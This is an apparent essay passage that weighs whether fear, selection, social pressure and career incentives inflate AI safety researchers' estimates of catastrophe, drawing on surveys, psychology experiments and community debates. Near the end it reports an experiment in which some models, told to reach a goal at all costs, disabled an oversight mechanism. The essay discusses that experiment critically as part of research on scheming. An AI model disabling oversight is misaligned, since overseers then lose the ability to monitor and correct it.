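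After the session, participants also agreed more strongly that other people looked down on graduates like them. Yet many had told the chatbot to play a snob, so its insults were poor evidence of what Koreans think. This looks like an exposure effect, produced in less than an hour. It may not last, because Kim and colleagues took their measurements straight afterwards, and without a control group we can't tell whether an hour spent remembering past slights would have done the same. Exposure might also have the opposite effect over time. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud a person's judgement, presumably by making it seem less serious than it is.

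People can evidently find AI work distressing without thinking about extinction, so high rates of strain among safety researchers don't show that thinking about extinction is the cause. But red-teamers have a burden that most office workers lack, and we can't tell from their distress whether thinking about extinction would add to it.

### A comparison that could separate the explanations

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, used a better design. They compared 19 content moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled harmless data or did technical support. The groups had similar pay, hours, education and types of employer. On a self-report questionnaire, 42% of the moderators and 31% of the comparison group scored above the cut-off for depression, but the difference was not statistically significant.

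In clinical interviews, three of the moderators had a current mood disorder and none of the comparison group did. Moderators also scored much higher for post-traumatic stress, though mostly below clinical levels. Part of that gap seems to come from the scoring, because the interviewers rated these symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which all 19 moderators had but only one person in the comparison group did. Poor workplace culture was associated with worse depression, whereas daily hours of disturbing content predicted little, perhaps because employers limited those hours. Gauthier and colleagues had no measurements from before people took these jobs, so they could not rule out that the moderators already differed from the comparison group.

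A similar study of AI safety could compare safety researchers with other researchers in the same laboratory, matched for seniority, pay and type of contract. It would need clinical interviews as well as questionnaires, and it would have to ask everyone for a risk estimate, since people who build AI models may also fear catastrophe. If the subject causes the strain, people with high estimates should be more distressed whichever team they are on. If ordinary pressures cause it, distress should vary with contracts, managers and workload. Because fear of catastrophe can make people work longer hours, the study would have to report its results with and without an adjustment for hours.

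The study would also have to be large. It would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% burnout in one and 45% in the other. A single group of 170 is more than a quarter of the technical safety posts in McAleese's count, so several laboratories would have to take part.

A cheaper study would follow MATS fellows as they look for work. Some will get permanent jobs and others will keep applying for grants. If those with permanent jobs begin to sleep better while their risk estimates stay the same, job insecurity probably caused their poor sleep.

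## The view that fear and constant attention raise perceived risk

A researcher's daily work could distort her judgement of the risk even if short contracts cause most of the strain. She repeatedly imagines a catastrophe in detail, which makes it easier to picture. People often judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, so the catastrophe starts to seem more likely. Imagining it also frightens her, and frightened people tend to see more danger. Her colleagues have imagined the same scenes, so their worry seems to confirm her own.

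Talking with colleagues over lunch shouldn't by itself raise the group's average estimate of the risk. If colleagues move towards one another's views, the pessimists' estimates fall about as much as the optimists' rise. The average rises only if something biases the exchange upward, for example if the most worried people talk the most or everyone counts the same evidence several times. Suppose a paper justifies doubling the odds of catastrophe. A researcher who starts at 5% should move to about 10%. If she doubles her odds again for each of two colleagues who are worried because they read the same paper, she ends up at about 30%.

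### Experiments on imagination and mood

Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. Carroll published the result in 1978, along with a similar one about a university football team's coming season.

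His participants imagined an outcome once, whereas a safety researcher may imagine a catastrophe hundreds of times. But she also spends much of her time imagining how to prevent one. By the same reasoning, that should make prevention seem more likely, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

Mood affects estimates of risk more broadly. In experiments published in 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had students read a short news report of someone's death and then estimate how often various misfortunes happen. The students' estimates rose for all of them, including bankruptcy and divorce, and rose just as much for dangers unrelated to the story. A story about good fortune lowered estimates by a similar amount.

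This suggests a way to check safety researchers for the same effect. If gloom has raised a researcher's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, it should also have raised her estimates of deaths from house fires or lightning, which anyone can compare with official statistics. If those estimates are accurate, gloom probably hasn't raised her estimate of the AI risk, though she might still overestimate it because she has pictured a catastrophe so often.

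Unpleasant emotions can affect perceived risk differently. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people, like happy people, gave optimistic ones. They found this both in people prone to fear or anger and in people they had made afraid or angry. Safety researchers have reasons to feel both emotions. One who is afraid of AI may overestimate the risk, while a colleague who is angry with AI companies may underestimate it.

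Some results in the original studies narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, even with a lenient test. In *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, Lu, Efendić and Feldman repeated three of the four studies with 780 Americans recruited online. Their sample was large enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.12, which would account for less than 2% of the variation between people. The predicted pattern appeared for people's overall optimism about their future, for pleasant events, and for ambiguous events, where it is unclear how far people can predict or control what happens. It did not appear for unpleasant events or for willingness to take risks.

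This is mixed evidence for the exposure claim. AI catastrophe is ambiguous, and emotion should matter for ambiguous events, but it is also about as unpleasant as an event can be. The failed prediction covered anger and happiness as well as fear, so fearful people may still be more pessimistic about bad events. However, Lu and colleagues asked people about their own lives, such as how their chances compared with other people's, not about the fate of humanity. They also left out the study that aroused emotions, the only one of the four that could show that fear causes pessimism.

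Research after the attacks of 11 September 2001 provides better causal evidence. In a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, fear raised estimates of risk and anger lowered them, whether people already felt the emotion or researchers had induced it. The effect of fear is therefore not confined to students.

The effect may still be weaker in experts. Their judgements of familiar hazards follow annual death statistics closely, while other people's often don't. But AI safety researchers have no such statistics, so their expertise may protect them less than an epidemiologist's does. The experiments also measured effects only within minutes, so they don't show whether years of exposure make those effects accumulate or fade.

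### Valentine's argument about frightened communities

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, argued that a community of worried people who spend years together can magnify its own fear. Experiments on separate individuals can't test this. Valentine co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), whose workshops on reasoning led some participants into AI safety, in 2012 and left in 2018. In his LessWrong profile, he writes that he later realised he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

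He accepts that AI is a real danger but distrusts the desperate tone of the discussion. His parents had lived through predictions of unbreathable air, ruinous overpopulation and disaster at the turn of the millennium. His father thought that people who can't face their own death project that fear onto the world, and so come to see a plausible problem as the end of everything.

In Valentine's own version, many very clever people were hurt in infancy, before they had words or even a concept of other people. The pain colours how they see the whole world, and they can express it only by describing the world as horrifying. When others agree, they feel heard for a moment but not comforted, so they describe it in still darker terms. A group of such people would talk itself into a consensus on doom. Valentine is not attached to the details and is not sure that any of this is happening.

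He also thinks such a group would have trouble noticing the problem. When someone suggests that fear is distorting people's view, the others can truthfully reply that the danger is real, and the discussion stops. A friend of his compared the talk about AI to a Shepard tone, an audio illusion in which the pitch seems to keep rising but never gets higher.

Valentine therefore proposed a check in January 2028, 31 months after his post. He expected people to say by then that AGI would take slightly longer than they had thought but was still imminent. If the situation felt "basically like it does today", he wanted the community to stop and reconsider its focus on doom, and perhaps to put emotional work ahead of AI strategy. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a set level. The check has to be agreed in advance because people with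 distorted judgement would always find a reason to carry on. He chose the date partly because people could by then compare events with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress.

Valentine's best evidence is his own experience. In about 2015, he was telling a man at a retreat that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The man said Valentine seemed upset and offered him a hug, and Valentine began to cry. He still thinks his ideas were sensible, but he hadn't noticed how upset he was. People can evidently miss the fear behind their own arguments, but the story doesn't show that fear had made his risk estimate too high.

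### Objections to the argument and ways to test it

Many commenters thought 2028 was too early. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, and that a calm 2028 would be consistent with about 80% of recorded predictions. Valentine replied that he hadn't known this, because almost everything he heard was about the next few years. He later conceded that he had made some wrong assumptions and that choosing a date was much harder than he had thought.

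Valentine had belonged to the community for 14 years and still thought its members expected AGI sooner than they did, a mistake that supports part of his case. As another commenter pointed out, the most alarming forecasts get the most attention, and *AI 2027* had its own website with elaborate animations. A researcher who absorbs her colleagues' views in the same way could overestimate how worried they are, and then shift her own view towards that mistaken average.

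January 2028 is unlikely to feel like June 2025, because AI is already far more capable. One commenter said that if AI produced no groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027, he would lower his probability that current methods lead to superintelligence from about 80% to about 70%. AI has since produced such results in mathematics. The sense of acceleration is therefore not just an illusion. But as another commenter noted, the speed of progress is weak evidence of how dangerous superintelligence will be. Researchers may be right that AI is advancing fast and still overestimate the chance of catastrophe.

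One *AI 2027* co-author also replied. He said he had honestly expected AGI that soon, but that over the past year his forecast had moved about a year later, to an even chance by the end of 2028. He found this a relief because his timelines had not lengthened from 2020 to 2024. The change fits Valentine's prediction that forecasts would slip a little while AGI stayed just around the corner. But an honest forecaster who had learned something would also have moved his date, so the reply can't show whether Valentine was right.

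Other commenters on *Consider chilling out in 2028* disliked the talk of trauma. One thought it too close to Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's word for explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that he is. Another said they were probably more traumatised than most people in the community, yet expected AI to take much longer. A third suggested the simpler motive that nobody has to deal with overdue bills or dirty dishes if the world is about to end. Valentine can accept most of this, because his broader claim is only that some emotional need makes the danger look worse. But that claim is very hard to disprove, because any emotional need would fit it.

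Valentine argued that even a compelling argument for doom could not show whether people were perceiving a real catastrophe or projecting their terror. A commenter replied that people can be both terrified and right. On this view, researchers should still estimate the chance of catastrophe, making some allowance for fear. Suppose a researcher's estimate was 5% and the arguments raised it to 20%. If she decides that half their force came from fear, she should lower her estimate to about 10%. That is a large correction, but a 10% chance of catastrophe is still a good reason to do her job.

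Some commenters saw no need to wait for 2028. One proposed looking at what people pay attention to. He thought that predicting when AGI will arrive was emotionally gripping but less important for strategy, while interpretability was important but not very exciting. Too much attention to dates would therefore suggest that people were being led by emotion, and he guessed that this was true of most people involved in AI safety. But more than half of the full-time positions in McAleese's count are technical, which suggests that people in paid jobs spend most of their time on something other than dates. It is also hard to say how much attention to dates is too much.

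A more direct proposal was to measure how people feel, using a standard mood questionnaire called PANAS or heart-rate data from smartwatches. One could then check whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of the danger, and whether those who take up exercise or meditation become less likely to believe in it. Valentine liked the idea but warned that many other factors could confuse the results.

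The exercise comparison would be most useful as a randomised trial. Half of a group of anxious researchers would get treatment for anxiety straight away, and the rest a few months later. Everyone would estimate the risk before and after the first half's treatment. If the treated half's estimates fell further, and both halves had seen the same news about AI, fear had probably been keeping their estimates up. Nobody seems to have run such a trial.

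### Disorientation around MIRI and CFAR

Some people who ran or worked for early AI safety organisations have described how a group can affect its members' thinking. Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's leaders, had talked over 12 years with a few hundred people who were beginning to take radical AI scenarios seriously. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) guessed that this change in outlook is often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. People wondered whether they could ever justify buying hot cocoa again, or couldn't enjoy sitting on a beach with friends. Some asked whether honesty still mattered when the stakes were so high, or decided that a random employee of an AI safety organisation must know better than they did what to do with their lives.

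That last reaction bears most directly on risk estimates. If newcomers defer to people already in the field, their agreement adds no independent evidence, no matter how many of them agree.

Salamon also thought CFAR had unintentionally weakened people's defences against bad ideas. She calls the process a reality-masking puzzle, a problem that people solve by learning not to see something. As a maths tutor, she had once unknowingly learned to prompt her students to act as if they understood her, which made the lessons feel successful and hid the students' confusion.

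Something similar could happen at workshops. Many people say "I don't know" when they lack good evidence, or instinctively dislike certain ideas and groups. These habits can stop them from thinking about AI risk at all, so someone who wants to help may teach them to set the habits aside. People who do this may reach true conclusions they would otherwise have dismissed, but they also lose some protection against false ones. Salamon guessed that the amount of reality-masking at CFAR was "strategically significant" but not overwhelming.

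She had no obvious motive to exaggerate the faults of her own organisation, and she had seen many cases. But her account is an impression, without a comparison group, and it mostly concerns newcomers. It also suggests that researchers can't easily avoid the problem by keeping the subject abstract. Some people told her that AI risk was only abstract to them, then burst into tears when asked certain questions. She also thought that picturing a problem vividly helps people do good research on it. If she is right, the same habit may also expose researchers to the bias that Carroll found.

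Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2015 to 2017, gave a much darker account in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She described heavy pressure to believe that AGI was near. When she disagreed, someone in the community told her that she must think she reasoned better than Yudkowsky. MIRI had also become secretive. She and others were told not to ask what their colleagues were working on, and people discouraged her from publishing a forecast of when AGI would arrive, in case the discussion brought it closer.

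Taylor describes a person who noticed that his timelines only ever got shorter, so he decided to make the whole change at once. This is good reasoning if evidence is driving the trend, since someone who can predict which way he will change his mind should already have changed it. But if fear or social pressure is driving it, he has only distorted his estimate sooner.

Taylor (2021) wrote in *Occupational Infohazards* that her job had required her to think seriously about scenarios in which an AI tortures vast numbers of people. She came to believe that she could do immense harm, even through her own thoughts. In October 2017 she had what she describes as a psychotic break, which involved psychedelic drugs, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She saw her belief that she was creating hell as a natural extension of thinking about those scenarios for her job.

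Others disputed much of this. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander blamed a circle around a former head of MIRI, saying the circle encouraged drug use and distrust of institutions. The former head disagreed, and Alexander added a note saying so. Taylor replied that she had taken psychedelics before she knew the former head well, that he was only a small part of what had influenced her, and that at least two other former MIRI employees had suffered psychosis without much contact with him. She put more weight on the organisations' structure than on any individual.

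Soares thought Taylor was honestly reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some conversations. For example, when he talked about what "we" must do to save the world, he meant humanity, but she thought he meant MIRI. He broadly endorsed the recollections of another former colleague, who agreed that MIRI's leaders had repeatedly tried to persuade staff that AGI might be near. The colleague thought the leaders sincerely believed this. The colleague also didn't remember a rule against knowing roughly what others were working on, and had kept close friends outside the community.

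These accounts don't establish why Taylor became ill, and a crisis with so many possible causes is weak evidence about whether ordinary researchers slowly raise their estimates. Her description of secrecy is more useful. If colleagues announce that AGI is close but can't say why, a researcher has to decide whether to trust them without being able to check whether they are all relying on the same evidence. But the pressure did not simply produce agreement, since Taylor continued to doubt that AGI was near. The short forecast was not necessarily a distortion either. She recalled a prominent researcher telling people in early 2017 that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away, or between 2022 and 2032, which looks much more reasonable today than it did to many people then.

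### Whether long exposure dulls fear

Therapists treat many fears by having patients repeatedly face or vividly imagine what they fear until it frightens them less. Years of planning for AI catastrophe might do the same for a safety researcher. She would then find catastrophe easy to picture but no longer frightening, so the ease of imagining it could still raise her estimate of the risk after fear had stopped doing so.

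Some people who responded to Valentine had become calmer. One took about a decade to get over the despair of learning about existential risk and failing to meet their own moral standards, and now felt happier and more productive. Another had worked 50 to 70 hours a week for much of the past decade without feeling especially gloomy. His bad periods had more to do with his immediate surroundings than with how soon he expected AGI.

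Fear of AI may fade less reliably than a phobia. A patient who fears spiders gets better partly because she handles them and nothing terrible happens, but AI researchers keep seeing news that gives them new reasons for alarm. One commenter who thought doom before 2030 was quite plausible said that he tended to relax over time, until OpenAI did something dramatic or a new paper made him check whether he had been too optimistic. Some of those papers turned out to be bogus, but he had to read them to find out. Therapists' reports of a chronic state of emergency also suggest that some people never get used to the danger.

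People who get used to the fear are also more likely to stay in the field and describe how they feel. Another commenter knew a student who had planned to work on AI alignment, took on far too much because everything seemed urgent, and had a breakdown. By the commenter's account, the student is now a depressed nihilist. A survey of experienced researchers would miss people like this student, and could make long exposure look more calming than it is.

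A researcher who becomes calmer doesn't necessarily correct a distorted estimate. She may settle on 30% while frightened and never reconsider it, because her plans and her colleagues' plans come to depend on it. She may also become so used to alarming results that she gives a new one too little weight, in which case long exposure would lower her estimate. The worker who spoke to Zhang and colleagues had a similar fear about hardened moderators.

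Calm people can hold alarming views of AI. The commenter who thought doom before 2030 quite plausible was not particularly scared, and Brennan's interviewees calmly expected superintelligence within a few years. This suggests that fear alone does not keep estimates high, though these people may have formed their views when they were still afraid.

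## The view that researchers overrate their own field

A researcher who has never been afraid of AI could still overrate the danger, because she has other reasons to want her field to matter. She probably joined because she already took AI catastrophe seriously. The work then gave her a purpose and standing among people she admires, and in time her salary and her employer's grants came to depend on the danger being real. Some people who raise this suspicion are hostile to AI safety, but others once hoped to work in it or still think the risk is important.

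### How selection can fill a field with high estimates

Imagine 1,000 people who have all heard the case for existential risk from AI. They disagree about how large the risk is, and the more worried ones are more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

| Risk estimate | People | Share who join | Members of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 250 | 2% | 5 |
| 20% | 120 | 10% | 12 |
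| 50% | 30 | 50% | 15 |

The average estimate among the 1,000 is 5.75%. The 32 who join average about 32%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Someone who puts the risk at 5% when she joins will find that 27 of her 31 colleagues put it at 20% or more. She may assume that they studied the evidence and reached similar estimates independently. If she raises her own estimate for that reason, selection has led to an exposure effect.

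Whether the 32 are wrong depends on why the 1,000 disagreed, which the table doesn't show. If they all had the same evidence and differed only by chance error, the field has mostly attracted people who overestimated the risk, and they should lower their estimates. But if the 30 people at 50% had studied the subject longest, the other 970 should move towards them.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, favours the explanation that selection inflates researchers' estimates of the risk. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce that belief. If election forecasters shared a bias towards incumbents, a few elections would expose it, but there is no comparable way to expose a shared bias about extinction.

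The essay also raises doubts about forecasters, because many belong to effective altruism and people who worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected the reverse, that forecasters who put the risk above 1% might already have left to work on AI safety, leaving the less worried ones behind. Both explanations are plausible but neither is supported by data, so selection can seem to explain a gap in either direction.

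Selection usually changes the average of a small field much more than the average of everyone outside it. In the example, the 968 people who stay out average 4.9%, less than one percentage point below the full group's average. But a small group of outsiders, such as superforecasters, could also be heavily selected, which matters when comparing them with experts.

Outsiders' estimates can also be hard to interpret. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that many machine-learning researchers don't treat literal extinction as a possible outcome. They may still give a probability when surveyed, but it needn't reflect a stable opinion.

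### An old attempt to measure selection

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an older analysis by AI Impacts, tried to measure this kind of selection. It covered predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be, and "optimistic" meant expecting it soon. In a set of public predictions from MIRI, the median person working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI.

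AI Impacts reasoned that people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. Other biases, such as wishful thinking, could also have contributed to the gap, so this selection effect probably explained at most 20 years of it. Of 41 published predictions since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers, so anyone who averaged them would have got an early date.

The 20-year ceiling is unreliable because AI Impacts couldn't rule out expertise as a cause of the gap and accepted that it might push predictions either way. If knowing more about AGI made people expect it later, selection must have made their predictions more than 20 years earlier to leave a 20-year gap. Selection explains less than 20 years of the gap if knowing more made them expect AGI sooner.

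Since the AI Impacts analysis, AI has passed some milestones long before most forecasters expected, such as the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad. At least part of the gap that AI Impacts attributed to bias was probably due to foresight. This doesn't show that safety researchers are right about catastrophe, but people who enter a field because of an unusual belief are sometimes right.

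### Losing the doubters along the way

Selection can also happen while people are still deciding what to think. In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, Noosphere89 (2025) revived Philip Trammell's argument about what happens when people hear a long case one step at a time.

Suppose the case for AI risk has five steps, and at each step a fifth of the people still listening find a flaw and leave. Of 1,000 people, about 328 accept the whole case. But of the roughly 410 who reach the last step, four in five are convinced. Those who are convinced can also point out that, whichever step a sceptic rejects, four in five of the people who considered it thought it was sound. They would feel just as confident if the conclusion were false.

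One LessWrong reader was not persuaded that this explained his own views. At first he held back from believing in AI risk because he could imagine a clever person talking him into it. Over four years he read the critics and found that many hadn't understood the main points, which made him more worried. Noosphere89 accepted that bad objections are some evidence for a claim, but thought the filter limits how much anyone can learn from them. The filter would also make the objections worse, since someone who gives up at the second step of the argument is unlikely to write a good criticism of the fifth.

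### Who looks for arguments against the risk

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks AI risk is important but distrusts the highest estimates. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he put the chance of doom by 2070 at about 10% and thought estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong. One of his reasons was that a small, intelligent community had spent a long time producing arguments for the danger, while no community had put the same effort into arguments against it.

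A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety compared the debate over AI risk with Christian apologetics. More people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so even a fair-minded reader may find the defence better prepared. Similarly, someone who initially thinks AI risk is nonsense will probably do something else rather than spend years on a rebuttal. The forecaster added that the better-prepared side can still be right, as defenders of evolution were in their debates with creationists.

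The effect could be large. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and each one multiplies or divides the odds of catastrophe by 1.5. A reader who starts at 5% and hears all twenty should stay at 5%. But if people have found eight of the arguments for the danger and only three of those against it, she will end up at about 29% even if she judges every argument she has heard correctly.

Sempere said that MIRI paid people to communicate its research, whereas nobody was paid by a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". The MIRI employee he was debating replied that the machine-learning industry is far larger than AI safety and has strong reasons to argue that its products are safe. The employee also thought the debate had gone on long enough for both sides to have found most of the important arguments. If people have found all ten arguments for the danger and nine of those against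 it, the reader in the example ends up at only 7%.

The employee conceded, however, that the effort on the sceptical side had been shallower. People had looked for arguments that would win a casual conversation or fill an opinion piece, and seldom for ones that take years of full-time work. This is much of Sempere's point. An industry can employ many people and still produce few careful arguments about extinction if hardly any of them work on the question. Sempere is probably right that the search has been lopsided, but nobody has measured by how much.

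He also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates, and he suspected social pressure. Taking people away from their usual surroundings makes them more receptive to new ideas, whether true or not. The MIRI employee had a more innocent explanation. The idea of machines overthrowing humanity sounds so strange that most people need time, and others to talk to, before they can assess it at all. Both explanations predict that newcomers to the Bay Area will become more worried, so we can't tell from the rise in their estimates which is right.

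### The wish for meaning

A mathematician and computer scientist who had once hoped to work in AI safety later became much more sceptical and described three biases behind their earlier belief. One was a wish for significance. Their skills already brought them enjoyable work, money and respect, but not cosmic importance. AI safety offered that, because their work might decide whether the universe ended up lifeless or full of happiness.

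The sceptic also pointed to language. People talk about a "self-driving car" as if it had intentions, and trust it as they would a cab driver. The sceptic preferred "pre-driven car", as a reminder that engineers wrote the rules and that the car will fail in situations the rules don't cover. They had not found any argument for AI risk that was still convincing after being reworded in this way.

The translation suits older software better than today's AI agents. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that an agent working on a coding problem may download a software library without anyone telling it to. Describing such an agent as a set of rules its makers wrote in advance would be misleading too. But Summerfield and colleagues share the sceptic's worry about language, and ask researchers not to describe AI systems as if they had minds when the evidence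 doesn't require it.

The third bias came from stating probabilities as percentages, which makes an estimate with thirty zeros after the decimal point look absurd, so people settle on something like 1% instead. A commenter on Sempere's post similarly suspected that the popular estimate of 5% often meant only "can't rule it out".

After noticing these biases, the sceptic suggested that the chance of AI safety work being effective might be below 10⁻⁵⁰, which is roughly the chance of guessing which atom in the Earth someone has in mind. They called their defence of the number a very rough draft, but nobody has evidence about AI research that could justify such confidence. We can notice a bias without knowing how large a correction to make, and a person embarrassed about a former belief may correct too far.

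Someone who began worrying about AI early on, while studying genetics and economics, thought that explaining the belief by heroism got the psychology wrong. Most people who accepted the arguments in those days felt powerless. They saw no clear route to a solution and doubted they were qualified to look for one, so the belief made many of them anxious and despondent. The objection is reasonable, but it describes a time when the field had few jobs. A newcomer today can join a fellowship, and the therapists who spoke to Rodriguez had seen many patients start out elated.

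### People who first chose other causes

The same early worrier said that almost everyone they knew who was especially worried about AI had first planned to work on something else, such as poverty or factory farming. These people already had a cause that gave their lives meaning and didn't need another.

Survey data partly support this view. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question had changed the cause they prioritised since joining effective altruism. Respondents also had to choose one broad cause. Of those who chose the long-term future, which includes AI risk, 55% had changed cause. Global poverty was the cause people had most often left.

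If these figures hold for safety researchers, many of them were not already convinced when they arrived, and selection alone can't explain all of their concern. But people who changed their minds after joining a community may have done so through an exposure effect. Highly engaged members were more likely to have switched causes, and members of LessWrong were about 20 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar respondents to choose the long-term future. Better arguments or a wish to agree with friends could explain these differences.

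The survey is also limited as evidence about researchers, because most effective altruists don't work on AI, and the long-term future as a cause includes pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warned that its statistical models explained only a small part of the differences between people.

### The rewards of a high estimate

A high estimate may also bring status. According to AI as Normal Technology, people in AI safety seem to use a high p(doom) to signal their identity and their commitment to the cause. The MIRI employee agreed that there was social pressure but thought its direction depended on the group. In some groups of friends, the employee said, anyone who puts the risk below 90% seems stupid, while in others it seems stupid to think about AI risk at all. The employee thought the safest answer among effective altruists in 2023 was a medium probability, high enough to show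 concern but lower than MIRI's.

One reader of Sempere's post described another incentive. The reader found the arguments of very worried experts persuasive but lowered their estimates to allow for biases like those Sempere listed, and ended up near 5%. If many people do this, experts have a reason to exaggerate. An expert who believes the risk is 30% and expects readers to halve her estimate might be tempted to say 60%. Another commenter accepted that the incentive could exist but didn't see anyone acting on it.

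People can also become attached to a particular account of how AI will go wrong. Sempere (2025) wrote that some people want certain threat models to be right so badly that they bend the evidence to fit, but he gave no examples in the post. Still, the temptation is understandable, since a researcher who has spent five years on one kind of failure would lose a great deal if it turned out not to matter.

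### Jobs and grants that depend on the risk

A journalist sympathetic to effective altruism wrote that computer science majors had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science. An anonymous critic suspected that effective altruists would be warning about tubers if potato farming were the fashionable career.

Defenders replied that many of the first people to worry were mathematicians and philosophers, and that computer scientists were relatively hard to persuade. They also thought AI risk was a terrible excuse for working in AI, because it implies that ordinary AI research may be helping to cause a catastrophe. Someone looking for an excuse would do better to believe that AI will cure cancer. The critics answered that most safety researchers try to make AI work without backfiring and few try to stop it, so a person who enjoys building AI can worry about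 the risk and still take a job at an AI company.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter claimed that safety workers have a giant financial and status incentive to exaggerate the danger. Another was baffled by this, since anyone who wanted to be rich and famous could find many better careers. The first commenter replied that safety workers' job security still depended on the risk being high.

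These two were talking about different stages of a career. A wish for money can't easily explain why a talented programmer would enter AI safety, but it might affect what she believes ten years later, when her reputation and professional friendships are all in the field. The effect should depend on her alternatives. An engineer who could double her pay at a software company has little financial reason to fool herself, while someone who runs a charity that raises money to prevent AI catastrophe has much more to lose.

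Funding for AI safety is concentrated. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". A small circle of donors close to effective altruism also funds many of the programmes that train new researchers. In the Bay Area, researchers often have close friends or partners at AI companies or elsewhere in the field. The article warns that people in such a group may mistake agreement for truth.

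*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a similar network, in which the same overlapping communities give career advice, run the forums, make forecasts, publish research and award prizes. A young researcher could therefore find her job, her funding and most of her readers among people who already think the risk is serious. But relying on a funder doesn't always prevent criticism. Transformer published its article even though Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

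MIRI's history counts against the simplest version of the funding argument. According to a MIRI employee, its founders wanted to build AGI as quickly as possible, and Yudkowsky decided within a few years that it was dangerous. Their friends were mostly technology enthusiasts. Their first big donor, Peter Thiel, liked them because he thought they were enthusiasts too, and he stopped giving once he found them too gloomy. The employee doubted that MIRI had more money today than it would have had if it had been optimistic.

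If the employee's account is right, this is good evidence that money didn't create the original belief. It is weaker evidence about what keeps the belief going, because donors who care about AI risk appeared later, and an organisation well known for its pessimism would have found it hard to change its view.

A career motive doesn't favour the highest possible estimate either, because a safety researcher's job looks most worthwhile when the danger is serious and she can do something about it. She has little reason to go to work if the risk is one in a million, or if catastrophe is almost certain whatever she does. If careers distort estimates, we should expect researchers to exaggerate both the risk and how much their own work reduces it. The researcher who froze at the Paris workshop had made that kind of mistake about interpretability.

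Accusations of financial bias also apply to some of the people who make them. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen divided those who want to restrict AI into "Baptists", naive believers, and "bootleggers", cynics who expect to profit from regulation. Andreessen himself has a large financial interest in AI. According to TIME, his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. Self-interest alone is not enough to refute his view of AI risk or the views of the people he criticises.

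### Why a motive does not show an error

Suppose a critic could prove that a safety researcher would put the risk of AI catastrophe at 30% whatever the evidence was. Her estimate would then be no evidence about the risk, and we should believe whatever we would have believed without it, which might be 1% or 40%. To count her worry as a sign of safety, we would need some reason to think that people like her worry more when the risk is lower.

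The early worrier who objected to the talk of heroism also noticed that critics can dismiss anyone by pointing to motives. They can say that computer scientists who worry about AI are promoting their own subject, and that chefs and musicians who worry about it don't know what they are talking about. Nuclear physicists were right that their subject was important, even though they had a great deal to gain from persuading governments of it.

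A motive is still a good reason to check someone's work, as research on ape language showed. Summerfield and colleagues describe how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s taught chimpanzees and a gorilla to use signs. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many scientists thought apes had begun to master language. The researchers had reason to hope so, because some had raised the animals like their own children and success would have made them famous.

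Herbert Terrace was as hopeful as the rest, and imagined taking his chimpanzee, Nim, to the African jungle as an interpreter. He also recorded Nim's sessions with his trainers, and when he studied the videos he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, repeatedly demanded an orange. Terrace had the same motive as his colleagues, but he found the mistake because he had collected data that could prove him wrong.

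Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, fear a similar mistake in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. A small, close-knit group writes most of the papers, and its members have argued that AGI may be near. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal at all costs because nothing else mattered, and some models then disabled an oversight mechanism. Without a comparison that uses a milder instruction, we can't tell how much of this behaviour came from the wording. Summerfield and colleagues want such comparisons because they take the risk seriously.

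It isn't clear how often researchers check one another's results. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. The first result is less bad than it sounds, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. Navaie also coded the papers alone and didn't compare them with other machine-learning papers, so the pilot can't show whether safety researchers check their work less than other machine-learning researchers do.

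## The view that the stronger biases lead people to underrate the risk

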